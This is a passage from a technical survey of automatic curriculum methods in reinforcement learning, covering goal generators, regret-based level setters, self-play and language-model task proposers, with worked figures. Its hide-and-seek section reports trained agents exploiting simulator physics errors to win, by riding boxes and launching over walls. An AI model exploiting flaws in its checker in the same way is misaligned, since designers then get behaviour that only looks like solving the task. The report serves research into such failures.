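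When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by progress worked better than sampling them uniformly or preferring those of intermediate difficulty. Of the two kinds of learner tested, only the one that could use behaviour learned for other goals as a subroutine gained lastingly from forecasts, which raised its average success from 25.5% to 31.3%. The researchers tuned the shared settings using the progress-only teacher, which may have favoured it over the other methods, including the one with forecasts.

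The square root in the score makes the teacher less selective. A goal that improves four times as fast gets only twice the practice, whereas the fourth power that Fournier and colleagues used would give it 256 times as much. The square root protects against mistaking noise for progress, but it gives more practice to goals where the learner is stuck. Other teachers weight tasks by how close they are to a target instead of by a forecast.

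### How often teachers beat random choice

Sullivan (2025), in the University of Maryland doctoral thesis *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, notes that systematic studies of curriculum learning are limited and rarely go beyond toy environments. In *TeachMyAgent*, one of the larger comparisons, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) tested seven teachers against random choice on versions of the stump tracks that each made teaching difficult in a different way. The table gives the percentage of test tracks mastered when the teachers knew what reward counted as mastery but not which tracks were easy. The last column is for automatic domain randomization, the method OpenAI used for its robot hand.

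| Difficulty for the teacher | Random | ALP-GMM | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tracks impossible | 18.0 | 43.5 | 7.8 |
| Half of the tracks trivial | 18.0 | 43.0 | 22.2 |
| Learner reset twice during training | 27.8 | 41.6 | 21.2 |
| Easy and hard tracks scattered | 30.3 | 44.2 | 17.0 |
| Different bodies and learning algorithms | 22.3 | 31.3 | 15.6 |

ALP-GMM beat random choice on all five by statistically significant margins, with at least 32 runs in each case. Domain randomization had a lower average than random choice on four, and it can get stuck if its starting task is bad or surrounded by impossible tracks. When the researchers told the teachers where the easy tracks were, domain randomization finished in the top three on three of the five. SPDL did significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 15 experiments, partly because it trains for a bell-shaped distribution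 of tasks, while the test covered all tasks evenly.

These results support choosing tasks by measured progress when many tasks are impossible or trivial, since random choice then wastes most of the practice. They provide less evidence about collections in which most tasks are already useful, like the stump tracks for the four-legged walker. Several of the researchers had also developed ALP-GMM, and the tracks extend the ones they had designed to test it.

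Romac and colleagues also built a harder obstacle course, where the learner's body could be a walker, a fish or a climbing chimpanzee and the teacher had no information about which. The best teachers were again ones that needed no expert knowledge, but even with them the walker solved less than 60% of its test tasks and the fish less than 50%. The chimpanzee solved no more than 1% with any teacher, although it could learn to climb well when the researchers restricted practice to a suitable part of the course.

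## Generating new goals and keeping them tied to the target tasks

The teachers in the last section choose among tasks that a designer has defined, either as a list or as a range of settings such as stump heights. A goal generator creates new tasks and learns from the learner's results which ones have a useful difficulty, so nobody has to rank the tasks. But a goal can have an ideal success rate without helping the learner with the target tasks, so later methods add information about those tasks.

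### Goal GAN

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) wanted to train one policy that could go to any reachable position. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the learner came close enough to its goal position and 0 otherwise. They measured coverage, the average success rate over all reachable goals. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach every part of a U-shaped maze.

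Their system, Goal GAN, repeats a cycle:

1. A generator network proposes 200 goals, and the system adds 100 goals from earlier cycles so that the learner doesn't forget them.
2. The learner practises on all 300.
3. The system labels a goal suitable if the learner's success rate on it was between 0.1 and 0.9.
4. The generator trains on these labels, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into goals, and the discriminator scores them. The discriminator learns to give 1 to goals labeled "suitable" and −1 to both unsuitable goals and the generator's output. The generator learns to produce goals that score 0. An ordinary GAN learns only from examples to imitate, but Florensa and colleagues added the unsuitable goals as counterexamples because suitable ones were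 scarce.

A generator with random initial weights would mostly propose goals that an untrained learner can't reach, and every label would be "unsuitable". The researchers therefore let the untrained policy move around first, then trained the generator to propose positions the policy had visited.

They report that any lower limit up to 0.25 and any upper limit from 0.75 gave essentially the same results. This is to be expected if the learner makes four attempts at each goal, because every limit in those ranges then produces the same labels. A goal is suitable if it has at least one success and one failure. *DAPO*'s filter applies the same test to questions.

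In the maze, Goal GAN learned faster than training on random goals and two earlier methods of choosing goals. Training on random goals did very badly because most were impossible or still too hard. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal didn't help, because the robot learned to stand still to avoid increasing the penalty. Only about 20% of the generated goals were in the band at any time, yet Goal GAN did nearly as well as a method that drew random goals and kept only those in the band. That method needed orders of magnitude more attempts. In a simpler maze with several branches, coverage rose from 1.4% after the first cycle to 53% after ten and 98% after 100.

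Another experiment made the reachable region a thin slice of a larger space. In two dimensions the slice filled a fifth of the space, and in six dimensions less than a thousandth. Random goals became almost useless as the dimensions increased, while Goal GAN's coverage fell much less. (A distance-based reward solved this task perfectly, but only because the best route was always a straight line.)

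Goal GAN needs little knowledge of the target. The designer supplies a set of coordinates for goals and a way to check whether the learner has reached a goal, and the target is every goal the learner can reach.

### Practising backwards from the goal

Some tasks have a single goal that is hard to reach from far away. For these, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the goal fixed and generated starting positions. In one task, a simulated arm with seven joints had to slide a ring to the bottom of a 15 cm peg. In another, the arm had to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back.

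Training begins with the task already done, with the ring at the bottom of the peg. The system makes 50 random movements from there and saves the positions it passes through as possible starts. The learner practises from 200 of these, plus 100 earlier starts once some are available. The system then keeps the starts from which the learner succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and makes new random movements from those. The set of starts spreads outward as the learner improves.

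The random movements matter because most small changes to an arm's joint angles near a peg would push the ring through solid material, whereas any position the arm has moved to is physically possible. The learner must also be able to get back from that position, so the method assumes that the relevant movements are reversible. It would fail on a task like cracking an egg, because no random movement makes a cracked egg whole.

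When practice started from random positions within 40 cm, the arm succeeded in about 10% of attempts on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and only from starts where the task was nearly finished. With the reverse curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Spreading outward from every earlier start, suitable or not, also beat random starts but was slower than the reverse curriculum. Rewarding the arm for being close to the final position made little difference on the ring task and considerably hurt performance on the key task, where being closer often doesn't mean being nearer to finishing.

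The designer must know one state in which the task is complete and be able to put the learner into any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator and hard on a physical robot. The fixed goal keeps practice relevant to the target task, but the starting states spread out in every direction. Florensa and colleagues acknowledge that this is wasteful if the starting states that matter are far away in one particular direction.

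### Setter, solver and judge

Goal GAN had been tested only in fixed environments. In *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) wanted a method for environments that change between attempts, where most of the goals one can describe are impossible. In their 3D room, the learner had to bring a given colour, or two adjacent colours, to the centre of its view. If the goal was green and nothing in the room was green, it could carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at where they met.

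Their system has a setter that creates goals, a solver (the learner) and a judge that predicts the solver's success rate on a goal. The setter receives random numbers z and a requested success rate f, and outputs a goal S(z, f). Three terms shape its training:

- Validity makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the learner has achieved, including those it achieved by accident while attempting something else.
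- Feasibility penalises goals whose predicted success rate differs from f.
- Coverage penalises the setter for concentrating on a few goals.

The feasibility penalty is

(judge's prediction − log(f/(1 − f)))²,

where the prediction is also expressed as log-odds. If the system requests a success rate of 0.5 and the judge expects 0.9, the penalty is 4.8. If the request was 0.8, it is 0.7. The system draws f evenly from between 0 and 1, so the learner practises on goals of every difficulty instead of only those in a band. The judge can also learn from a single attempt per goal, whereas Goal GAN needs several to calculate a success rate.

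The number of terms needed depends on the task. Several combinations worked for single colours. Pairs of colours are achievable less often, and for these, removing any of the three terms made results much worse. In a 2D game about combining coloured objects, the feasibility term only made results more consistent. Letting the setter see the current surroundings helped in both worlds when the possible goals changed between attempts.

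Racanière and colleagues compared the setter with their own version of Goal GAN. Goal GAN matched the setter on a simple location-finding task but did worse on the colour task, where it tended to generate goals that were too easy. They suspect that having to separate possible goals from impossible ones kept its discriminator from estimating difficulty well. Each result is an average over only three runs.

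### Goals proposed by language models

These generators learn about a world from scratch, one attempt at a time, whereas a language model's training already gives it some information about which goals make sense. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman and others introduced in 2023, combines measured learning progress with a language model's predictions of which tasks would be interesting, given what the learner can already do. Progress alone is a poor guide when a task has endless variations, because a learner can make progress on collecting three stones, then four, then five, without learning anything new. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write new environments as code.

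SIMA 2, an agent for 3D video games that Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, uses one language model, based on Gemini, to propose tasks and another to score the agent's attempts. The agent then trains on this experience, so it can improve at a game without further human demonstrations. This method needs no game-specific check, but the two models may share blind spots. If both models are wrong about what a lever does, one can propose a pointless task and the other can reward the agent for completing it.

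A language model's judgment of which goals are interesting or sensible is also a proxy for relevance to the target tasks. The model may reject silly variations, but it has no information about what the designer needs unless the designer describes it.

### Suitable difficulty with the wrong goals

Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips. The task is difficult and new, and the car might well improve at it, so the task could pass a test of success rate, novelty or learning progress even though it is useless to passengers.

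Methods that generate new goals are more likely to produce useless ones than methods that choose from existing tasks, because nobody has checked the generated goals beforehand. Some goals are impossible, which the system can tell only after the learner has attempted them. Others are slight variations on something the learner can already do. Goal GAN limits these by storing an old goal only if it is far enough from the other stored goals, but this doesn't exclude goals that are far apart and need the same skill. Goals that are possible and varied but irrelevant to the target tasks are the hardest to remove, because nothing in the learner's results shows that they are irrelevant.

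Irrelevant goals also become more numerous as the space of goals grows. A space that is 20 steps wide in each dimension has 400 places to visit in two dimensions and 64 million in six. A route to one target crosses only a tiny fraction of them.

Racanière and colleagues addressed this by adding a fourth term to the setter's objective. Another network learns to tell the setter's goals from examples of the desired ones, and the setter is rewarded for making them harder to tell apart. In their test, the target goals were pairs of 12 bright colours. A learner that practised only on those pairs learned nothing, because it almost never achieved one by chance. With the original setter, the learner eventually learned to achieve them, and with the fourth term it did so much faster.

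In the object-combining game, the target was the hardest set of tasks, and practising only on these produced the fastest early progress. The learner could already do some of them, while the setter first had to learn which goals were possible. The targeted setter later overtook direct practice, but its advantage over the original setter was smaller than with the colours. The benefit of a curriculum therefore has to outweigh the time the setter needs to learn. The fourth term also requires example goals from the target.

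### Moving practice towards the target

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that automatic curricula usually assume the designer knows the target distribution, or how often each task will come up in the end. With teachers such as ALP-GMM, the learner practises on tasks from that same distribution. Self-paced reinforcement learning, developed by Klink and others, instead starts with a distribution of easy tasks and moves it towards the target. *cMALC-D* (2025) notes that this method orders tasks by the learner's own performance, without the separate model that Goal GAN needs to decide which tasks are learnable.

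The version for deep networks chooses the practice distribution that maximises

average return on practice tasks − α × (difference between practice and target).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two distributions and is zero when they are identical. A larger α pulls the practice distribution more strongly towards the target, and a further rule limits how far the practice distribution can move in one update.

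Suppose the target is to reach points about 50 cm away, with a bell-shaped spread of 10 cm. Practice has the same spread around a distance m, so the difference is (50 − m)²/200. Suppose also that the arm's success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at 0 cm to zero at c cm. Ignoring small corrections at the ends, the best practice distance is then

m = 50 − 100/(αc).

With α = 0.05, an arm that can't get beyond 50 cm practises at around 10 cm. When it improves to c = 100, practice moves to 30 cm, and at c = 200 it moves to 40 cm. The system has to raise α to close the rest of the gap. At α = 0.5, practice is at 49 cm.

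SPDL requires the designer to write the target down as a distribution, and the shape of that distribution matters. SPDL did badly in Romac and colleagues' comparison partly because the target wasn't bell-shaped. The method also treats tasks with similar settings as close to each other. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, but practice at reaching one may help the agent little in reaching the other.

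In 2024, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla proposed weighting tasks by both their difficulty and their correlation with the target tasks. A simplified version would multiply p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, by the correlation. A task with a 50% success rate and a correlation of 0.1 would score 0.025, while one with a 10% success rate and a correlation of 0.6 would score 0.054, so the learner would practise the harder but more relevant task. This method requires examples of the target tasks and good estimates of the correlations. Errors in those estimates can do as much damage as errors in measuring difficulty.

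### Estimating direction from the learner's own experience

*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) estimates relevance without prior information about how tasks relate. The designer supplies one target goal and a way to check whether it has been reached. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a critic, a network that predicts how well the policy will do. In *DISCOVER*, the critic's prediction V(a, b) is roughly minus the number of steps needed to get from a to b. The system trains several critics and uses their disagreement, σ, to measure uncertainty.

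Before each attempt, it picks one of the positions that the learner has already reached. It chooses the g with the highest value of

α × [V(start, g) + βσ(start, g)] + (1 − α) × [V(g, target) + βσ(g, target)].

The first bracket favours goals that the learner can reach, but not yet reliably. The second favours goals from which the target seems close or might be close. Once the learner reaches g, it moves at random for the rest of the attempt, which may take it somewhere new.

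Suppose the target is 100 steps east of the start, and the learner has reached one place 30 steps east and another 30 steps west. V from the start is −30 for both places, so the first bracket is the same for both. V from each place to the target is −70 for the eastern one and −130 for the western one, so the second bracket favors the eastern place. The system never proposes an impossible goal, because every candidate is a place the learner has already reached.

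A controller adjusts α to hold the success rate on chosen goals at about 50%. If the learner fails too often, α rises and reachable goals get more weight. If it succeeds too often, α falls and the goals move towards the target. A success rate of about 50% worked best among those tested.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared their method, DISCOVER, with goal selection that ignores direction, using mazes of two to six dimensions. The undirected methods eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three. DISCOVER succeeded in up to six, with success defined as reaching the target in at least 10% of attempts within 50 million steps. It also learned faster than the alternatives when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze and when an arm had to move a cube. In the arm task, always attempting the target beat some of the undirected methods, which had the arm move the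 cube to irrelevant places.

They also proved that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the distance to the target and doesn't depend on the size of the space. The proof assumes that V is a linear function of known features and that practice on nearby goals gives some information about the way to the target. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with neural networks. If the critics' early estimates of the direction are confidently wrong, the learner may go the wrong way for a long time, and the uncertainty term is the only protection. Replacing the learned direction with straight-line distance sped up learning only marginally, so the critics' estimates were good enough in these mazes.

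### Test-time curricula

Training several critics would take a lot of compute for a large language model. Hübotter and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DISCOVER, instead measured relevance by the similarity between texts. They call the result a test-time curriculum because the model receives the target questions, without their answers, and then trains for them.

The selection rule, SIFT, picks practice questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the target. It uses the model's internal representations to measure the similarity between questions, with 1 for identical ones. Suppose the first practice question has a similarity of 0.8 to the target, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.42 under the paper's settings. Adding a near-copy of that question would reduce it only to 0.39, while adding a different question with a similarity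 of 0.6 to the target and 0.3 to the first would reduce it to 0.27. SIFT therefore picks the different question, whereas a simple search for the most similar questions would collect near-copies.

The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, using the best score during training in both trained columns.

| Benchmark | Before training | 1,000 random questions | 1,000 selected questions |
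|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

Practice on random questions accounts for most of the improvement on every benchmark except CodeElo, where it accounts for a little over half. Some of the remaining gaps between selected and random questions are small; AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so 3.3 points is one question. But across three models and seven benchmarks, practice on selected questions beat practice on random ones in 18 of 21 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance.

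The difficulty filter that Hübotter and colleagues added for weaker models balances relevance against achievability, because SIFT then chooses only among questions inside the band of 0.2 to 0.6. The first estimates come from a stronger model's attempts at every question in the pool. After each batch, the questions just attempted take their measured success rates, and the odds of success on every other question change by

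new odds = old odds × R/(1 − R),

where R is the batch's average reward. After a batch with 60% success, an estimate of 0.20 rises to 0.27. Ten such batches would take it to 0.94, whether or not the model had improved, so these numbers aren't reliable measurements of difficulty. They work more like a controller. While the model succeeds more than half the time, the estimates keep rising, the easier questions leave the band and harder ones enter, until the success rate falls back to about 50%. Besides improving Qwen3-0.6B's mathematics scores, the rule raised its reward during training. The researchers didn't report a similar test on a stronger model.

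Models trained with a curriculum tied to one benchmark did best on that benchmark and much worse on unrelated ones, although training transferred well between similar mathematics benchmarks. Narrowing the target further had mixed results. Thirty separate curricula, one for each AIME 2025 question, outperformed a single curriculum for all of them, but separate curricula for biology, physics and chemistry did no better than a joint one.

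A fixed pool of questions also limits how relevant practice can be. For the strongest of the three models, training on selected questions led to a slightly lower score on AIME 2025 than training on random ones (45.8% against 47.5%). Training on the target questions themselves, with rewards for answers that agree with the model's own majority vote, reached 55.8%. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the pool had become the bottleneck for this model and suggest that models could generate their own practice questions.

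## Self-play and adversarial task setters

A fixed pool of practice tasks can run out of useful ones, and a goal generator needs a rule for identifying suitable goals. Competition can supply both the tasks and the rule. If a learner practises against an opponent that is also learning, the practice gets harder as the opponent improves, and nobody has to define difficulty. The opponent can be another player in a game or a task setter rewarded for challenging the learner. The choice of reward matters because a setter rewarded only for the learner's failures will tend to set impossible tasks.

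### An opponent of equal strength

In symmetric self-play, a program plays a game against a copy of itself. Two identical copies each win 50% of the time at any skill level, counting a draw as half a win. The success rate therefore stays constant without a difficulty scale, a threshold or a controller. Against an older copy, an improving learner wins somewhat more often. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

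However, two players that have stopped improving also win half their games. Players can even cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Each new version beats the last, but none is better than the first. Training against a mixture of past versions makes such cycles less likely, because no single move beats all of those versions. Researchers also need fixed opponents to measure whether the learner is improving.

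Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) point out in *It Takes Four to Tango* that symmetric self-play applies only to zero-sum games.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned +1 whenever all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Players could also lock objects so the other team couldn't move them.

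No reward depended on the objects, but the players learned to use them in stages. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders learned to build shelters by blocking doorways with boxes. The seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could move.

After about 380 million games, the seekers found a way around this that the researchers hadn't planned. They used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box across the floor to the shelter and looked in from above. This worked because the simulator let players move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a player holding a box moved it too. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes as well. In other versions of the game, errors in the simulated physics let hiders push ramps out of the play area and let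 seekers launch themselves over walls.

The verifier was right to reward the seekers for riding the boxes, since they did see the hiders. But the skill depended on an error in the simulator and would be useless on a real floor. Competition gave the hiders a reason to find a defence against the trick, but it gave neither team a reason to avoid using such tricks. The two teams also had different jobs, so each discovery could give one side an advantage until the other found a way to counter it.

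### Alice and Bob

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced an opponent into tasks that have none, such as crossing a maze or turning a key. It trains two policies, Alice and Bob, which take turns controlling the same agent. Alice sets a task by doing it. When she stops, Bob must either undo what she did or, after a reset to the starting state, repeat it. Bob later attempts the target task.

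Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes and t_B the number Bob takes. Apart from a scaling factor, Bob earns −t_B and Alice earns

max(0, t_B − t_A).

If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps that Alice left him. With a limit of 30 steps for the two together, Alice's reward works out as follows:

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | t_B | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Succeeds in 3 steps | 3 | 0 |
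| 3 | Succeeds in 8 steps | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | Fails | 27 | 24 |
| 12 | Fails | 18 | 6 |

Alice's best task is the quickest one that Bob can't do. Once he can do it as fast as she can, it earns her no reward, so she has to find a slightly harder one. This should keep the curriculum just beyond Bob's ability.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analysed self-play in a simple world with finitely many states and predictable moves. They showed that at equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone, Bob knows a fastest route between every pair of states. Alice earns no reward at equilibrium, because on any task that rewarded her, Bob would be slower than she was and could improve. Bob also cannot be slower than necessary on a task that Alice never sets, because she could then earn a reward by setting it and taking the fastest route.

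In a small grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks became harder, involving no objects at first, then one, then two and three. An Alice that moved at random never used more than one. In a StarCraft task where the goal was to build soldiers, self-play sped up learning and led to a better final result than a bonus for visiting new states. On a swimming task, the agent earned rewards earlier with self-play than with rival methods but ended at about the same level as the best of them.

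These comparisons count only practice on the target task. In one version of the swimming experiment, three quarters of all steps were self-play, so total practice was four times the amount counted. The comparison would be fair if practice without the target's reward took negligible time and resources, as it might in a simulator.

The self-play tasks also have to resemble the target task. In the grid world's target task, Bob had to turn on a light. When the light was usually on at the start of self-play, undoing Alice's changes prepared Bob well because he often had to turn the light back on, while repeating her changes prepared him poorly because he often had to turn it off.

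### How Alice gets stuck

Alice maximizes her reward by repeating the one task that yields the most, so she has no incentive to vary the tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that in the swimming experiment she mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

Florensa and colleagues compared asymmetric self-play with their reverse curriculum in a maze. Bob learned faster than an agent trained from random starting positions, but he never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of starting positions. One reason was that Alice chose her movements from a bell-shaped distribution around a single action, so her policy tended to settle on one direction.

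Alice's reward can also disappear. If she takes 20 steps to reach a place and Bob has learned to return from it in 15, she earns zero. If Bob is also faster from all the nearby places, small changes to her policy earn zero too, and she has nothing to learn from. Florensa and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial Bob that could return from anywhere inside a circle. Alice learned to stop just outside it. When they enlarged the circle, her stopping place fell inside it, and she stayed there, earning zero.

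The Goal GAN paper made a similar criticism. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that it relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which they thought unlikely in practice. The enlarged circle does impose such a jump, but the failures in the maze came from ordinary training. Alice may be less prone to such failures when she chooses from a short list of actions, because her policy can then keep assigning probability to several directions.

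In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects using asymmetric self-play, in which one agent, Alice, sets goals for another, Bob. Alice earned a reward when Bob failed, and Bob learned partly by imitating her solutions to the goals he found difficult. The arm could then perform tasks it had not been trained on, such as stacking blocks and setting a table. Du and colleagues consider this approach very sample-inefficient because Bob can practise only what Alice has already learned to do. It did poorly in their own, smaller comparison.

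### Why rewarding failure produces impossible tasks

When Bob has to repeat what Alice did, she can't set him an impossible task, because she has just done it herself. A setter that builds tasks without doing them can set impossible ones. For example, a setter that designs mazes and is rewarded whenever the learner fails can guarantee its reward by walling off the goal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes that setters which minimise the learner's return tend to choose impossible levels, where a level is one configuration of the environment.

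Regret corrects for this by subtracting the learner's return from the best return that any policy could get on the same level:

regret = best possible return − learner's return.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0, so that the learner's average return equals its success rate p.

| Level | Best return | Learner's return | Setter's reward for failure | Regret | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
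| Impossible (goal walled off) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learnable | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Possible but never solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A setter rewarded with the regret gets nothing for an impossible level and little for an easy one. It gets the most for a level the learner has never solved, but the learner may have no successes to learn from there. Giving higher returns for faster solutions partly addresses this problem. If the best return is 0.9 on a short maze and 0.5 on a long one, and the learner can't solve either, the short maze has the higher regret. The setter therefore favours the simplest levels the learner can't yet solve, and moves to harder ones as the learner masters those.

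A minimax regret policy makes the learner's largest regret on any level as small as possible. In 2020, Michael Dennis and others proved that if a learner and a regret-maximising setter reach equilibrium, the learner has such a policy. This policy solves every solvable level if some single policy can do so and if every success earns more than every failure, by a margin larger than the spread of returns among successes or among failures. However, Beukman and colleagues point out that training is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

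### Setters that look for high regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which designers usually don't know. Dennis and others therefore trained a second learner, the antagonist, alongside the main one. Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret as

antagonist's return − learner's return,

and trains a third network to build levels that make this difference large. If the antagonist earns 0.8 on a maze and the learner 0.3, the setter earns 0.5. If the setter walls off the goal, both earn zero and so does the setter.

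This estimate of regret is accurate only if the antagonist is close to optimal. If both players succeed half the time on a level that a better policy would always solve, the estimated regret is zero but the true regret is 0.5. The estimate is also too low at the start of training, when neither player can do much and almost every level gives the setter no reward.

Du and colleagues tried to keep the two players from diverging by giving each its own setter. In their four-agent system, CuSP, one setter's reward is Alice's return minus Bob's on the same goal, and the other's is the reverse. Both players practise on both setters' goals. If Bob forgets how to reach a goal that Alice can still reach, Alice's setter can again earn reward by proposing it. The system stores old goals, updates their estimated regrets as the players change, and gives the setters a bonus for proposing varied goals.

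CuSP generally matched or beat Goal GAN, random goals and the Alice-and-Bob method on goals outside the practice range, but each method was run only three times. It was the only method that taught a simulated walker to reach a goal far to the right, which the walker did using its torso. CuSP's performance depended on the variety bonus and the updated memory as well as on regret. Random goals did well on the simpler navigation and manipulation tasks, where covering the whole space evenly was useful.

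Prioritized level replay (PLR) avoids training a setter. It generates levels at random, scores the learner's attempts at them and saves the levels with the highest scores for further practice. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Discrete Environments*, give its sampling rule as

chance of picking a level ∝ 1/rank^α + β × staleness,

where rank 1 is the highest score and staleness measures how long ago the learner last practised the level. With α = 1 and no staleness term, the top level comes up ten times as often as the tenth. The staleness term matters because an old score describes an earlier version of the learner. The original method scored levels by how wrong the learner's own predictions of its return had been. A later version, robust PLR, uses estimates of regret and trains the learner only on saved levels, so new random levels serve only as tests.

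ACCEL makes small random edits to the high-scoring levels. In a maze, an edit might add or remove a wall. If a maze with 12 walls is at the edge of the learner's ability, a version with 13 probably is too. Repeated edits can build complicated mazes that a random generator would almost never produce. If an edit makes a maze impossible to solve, the maze's true regret is zero, so an accurate score would exclude it.

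Chang and colleagues compared these methods on six simulated robots. During training, each robot's motor strength and the strength of gravity (or the thickness of the fluid, for a swimming robot) varied by up to 30%. The table averages the test results over the six robots, on a scale where 1 is the best score any method achieved on the unchanged robot.

| Method | Motors 22% weaker | Motors 45% weaker, gravity 11% stronger | Motors 45% weaker, gravity 33% stronger |
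|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| PAIRED | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

ACCEL beat random levels on all six robots in both of the harder tests, while PAIRED did worse than random levels on all six in the easiest and hardest tests. Chang and colleagues ran each method five times per robot but give no margins of error, so the agreement across robots is stronger evidence than any single difference in score. They had expected larger gains. They also found no clear trend in the settings that any method chose during training, so ACCEL's advantage did not come from a visible progression from easy to hard.

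### Whether the estimates measure regret

As *TRACED* (2025) explains, the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so these methods rely on substitutes for true regret. PLR and ACCEL often use Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), which is the learner's best return so far on a level minus the return its critic predicts. This score can be far from the true regret. If the learner always solves a level, for a return of 1, but its critic predicts only 0.7, MaxMC gives a score of 0.3 although the true regret is 0. On a solvable level where the learner has always failed, the true regret is 1, but the best return so far is 0, so the score can't be positive unless the critic predicts a negative return.

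Another common substitute, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the learner did better than its critic predicted and ignores the times it did worse. It therefore tends to be higher on levels where the learner exceeds the prediction than on levels that are too hard, where the learner is more likely to fall short.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both estimates on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser distance readings. They took 2,500 levels with success rates p spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with p(1 − p), which they call its learnability. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that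 the critic predicts returns badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They then selected levels directly by p(1 − p), in a method called Sampling for Learnability (SFL). By default, SFL tests the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 updates, it draws half of the practice from these and half at random, and then it tests the learner again. SFL outperformed PLR, ACCEL and random levels in four environments, including mazes and a version of the navigation task with several robots. In two of the four environments, the researchers gave SFL fewer training updates so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL.

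Their main test was unusually demanding. They ran each trained policy on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the small percentage where it had done worst. The second run matters because a policy does badly on some levels only by chance, so using the first scores would make every method seem worse than it is.

Rutherford and colleagues found that regret worked well where they could compute it exactly. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against the usual estimates of regret than against regret as an objective. SFL also needs fast simulators, since thousands of test attempts would be slow on a physical robot.

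Two papers from 2026 accept the criticism of the estimates but respond to it differently. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts p(1 − p) because of these findings. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) agree that the old estimates favour levels the learner already solves, but they propose a better estimate of regret because measuring success rates takes many more attempts.

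Their estimate is high when the learner reaches a promising position but fails to use it. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of an attempt, 0.8 halfway through and 0.1 near the end, with no reward along the way. If the prediction of 0.8 was right, a better policy could have earned at least that much, so the learner has lost about 0.7. The full method averages many such comparisons within an attempt. A critic that overestimates returns could still give a high score to an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the learner has never solved the level. This also removes solvable levels that the learner hasn't solved yet.

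Mead and colleagues combined the estimate with a new setter. PAIRED's setter builds a whole maze before it receives any reward, which makes it hard to learn which walls were useful. The new setter builds each part of the maze only when the learner first sees it, so it can receive a separate reward for each part. In large mazes, random generators rarely produce levels with a locked door across the only route and a key somewhere else. They report that the new estimate improved results for all the methods they tested, and that together with the new setter it outperformed existing methods, especially in large mazes.

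### When the worst levels cannot improve

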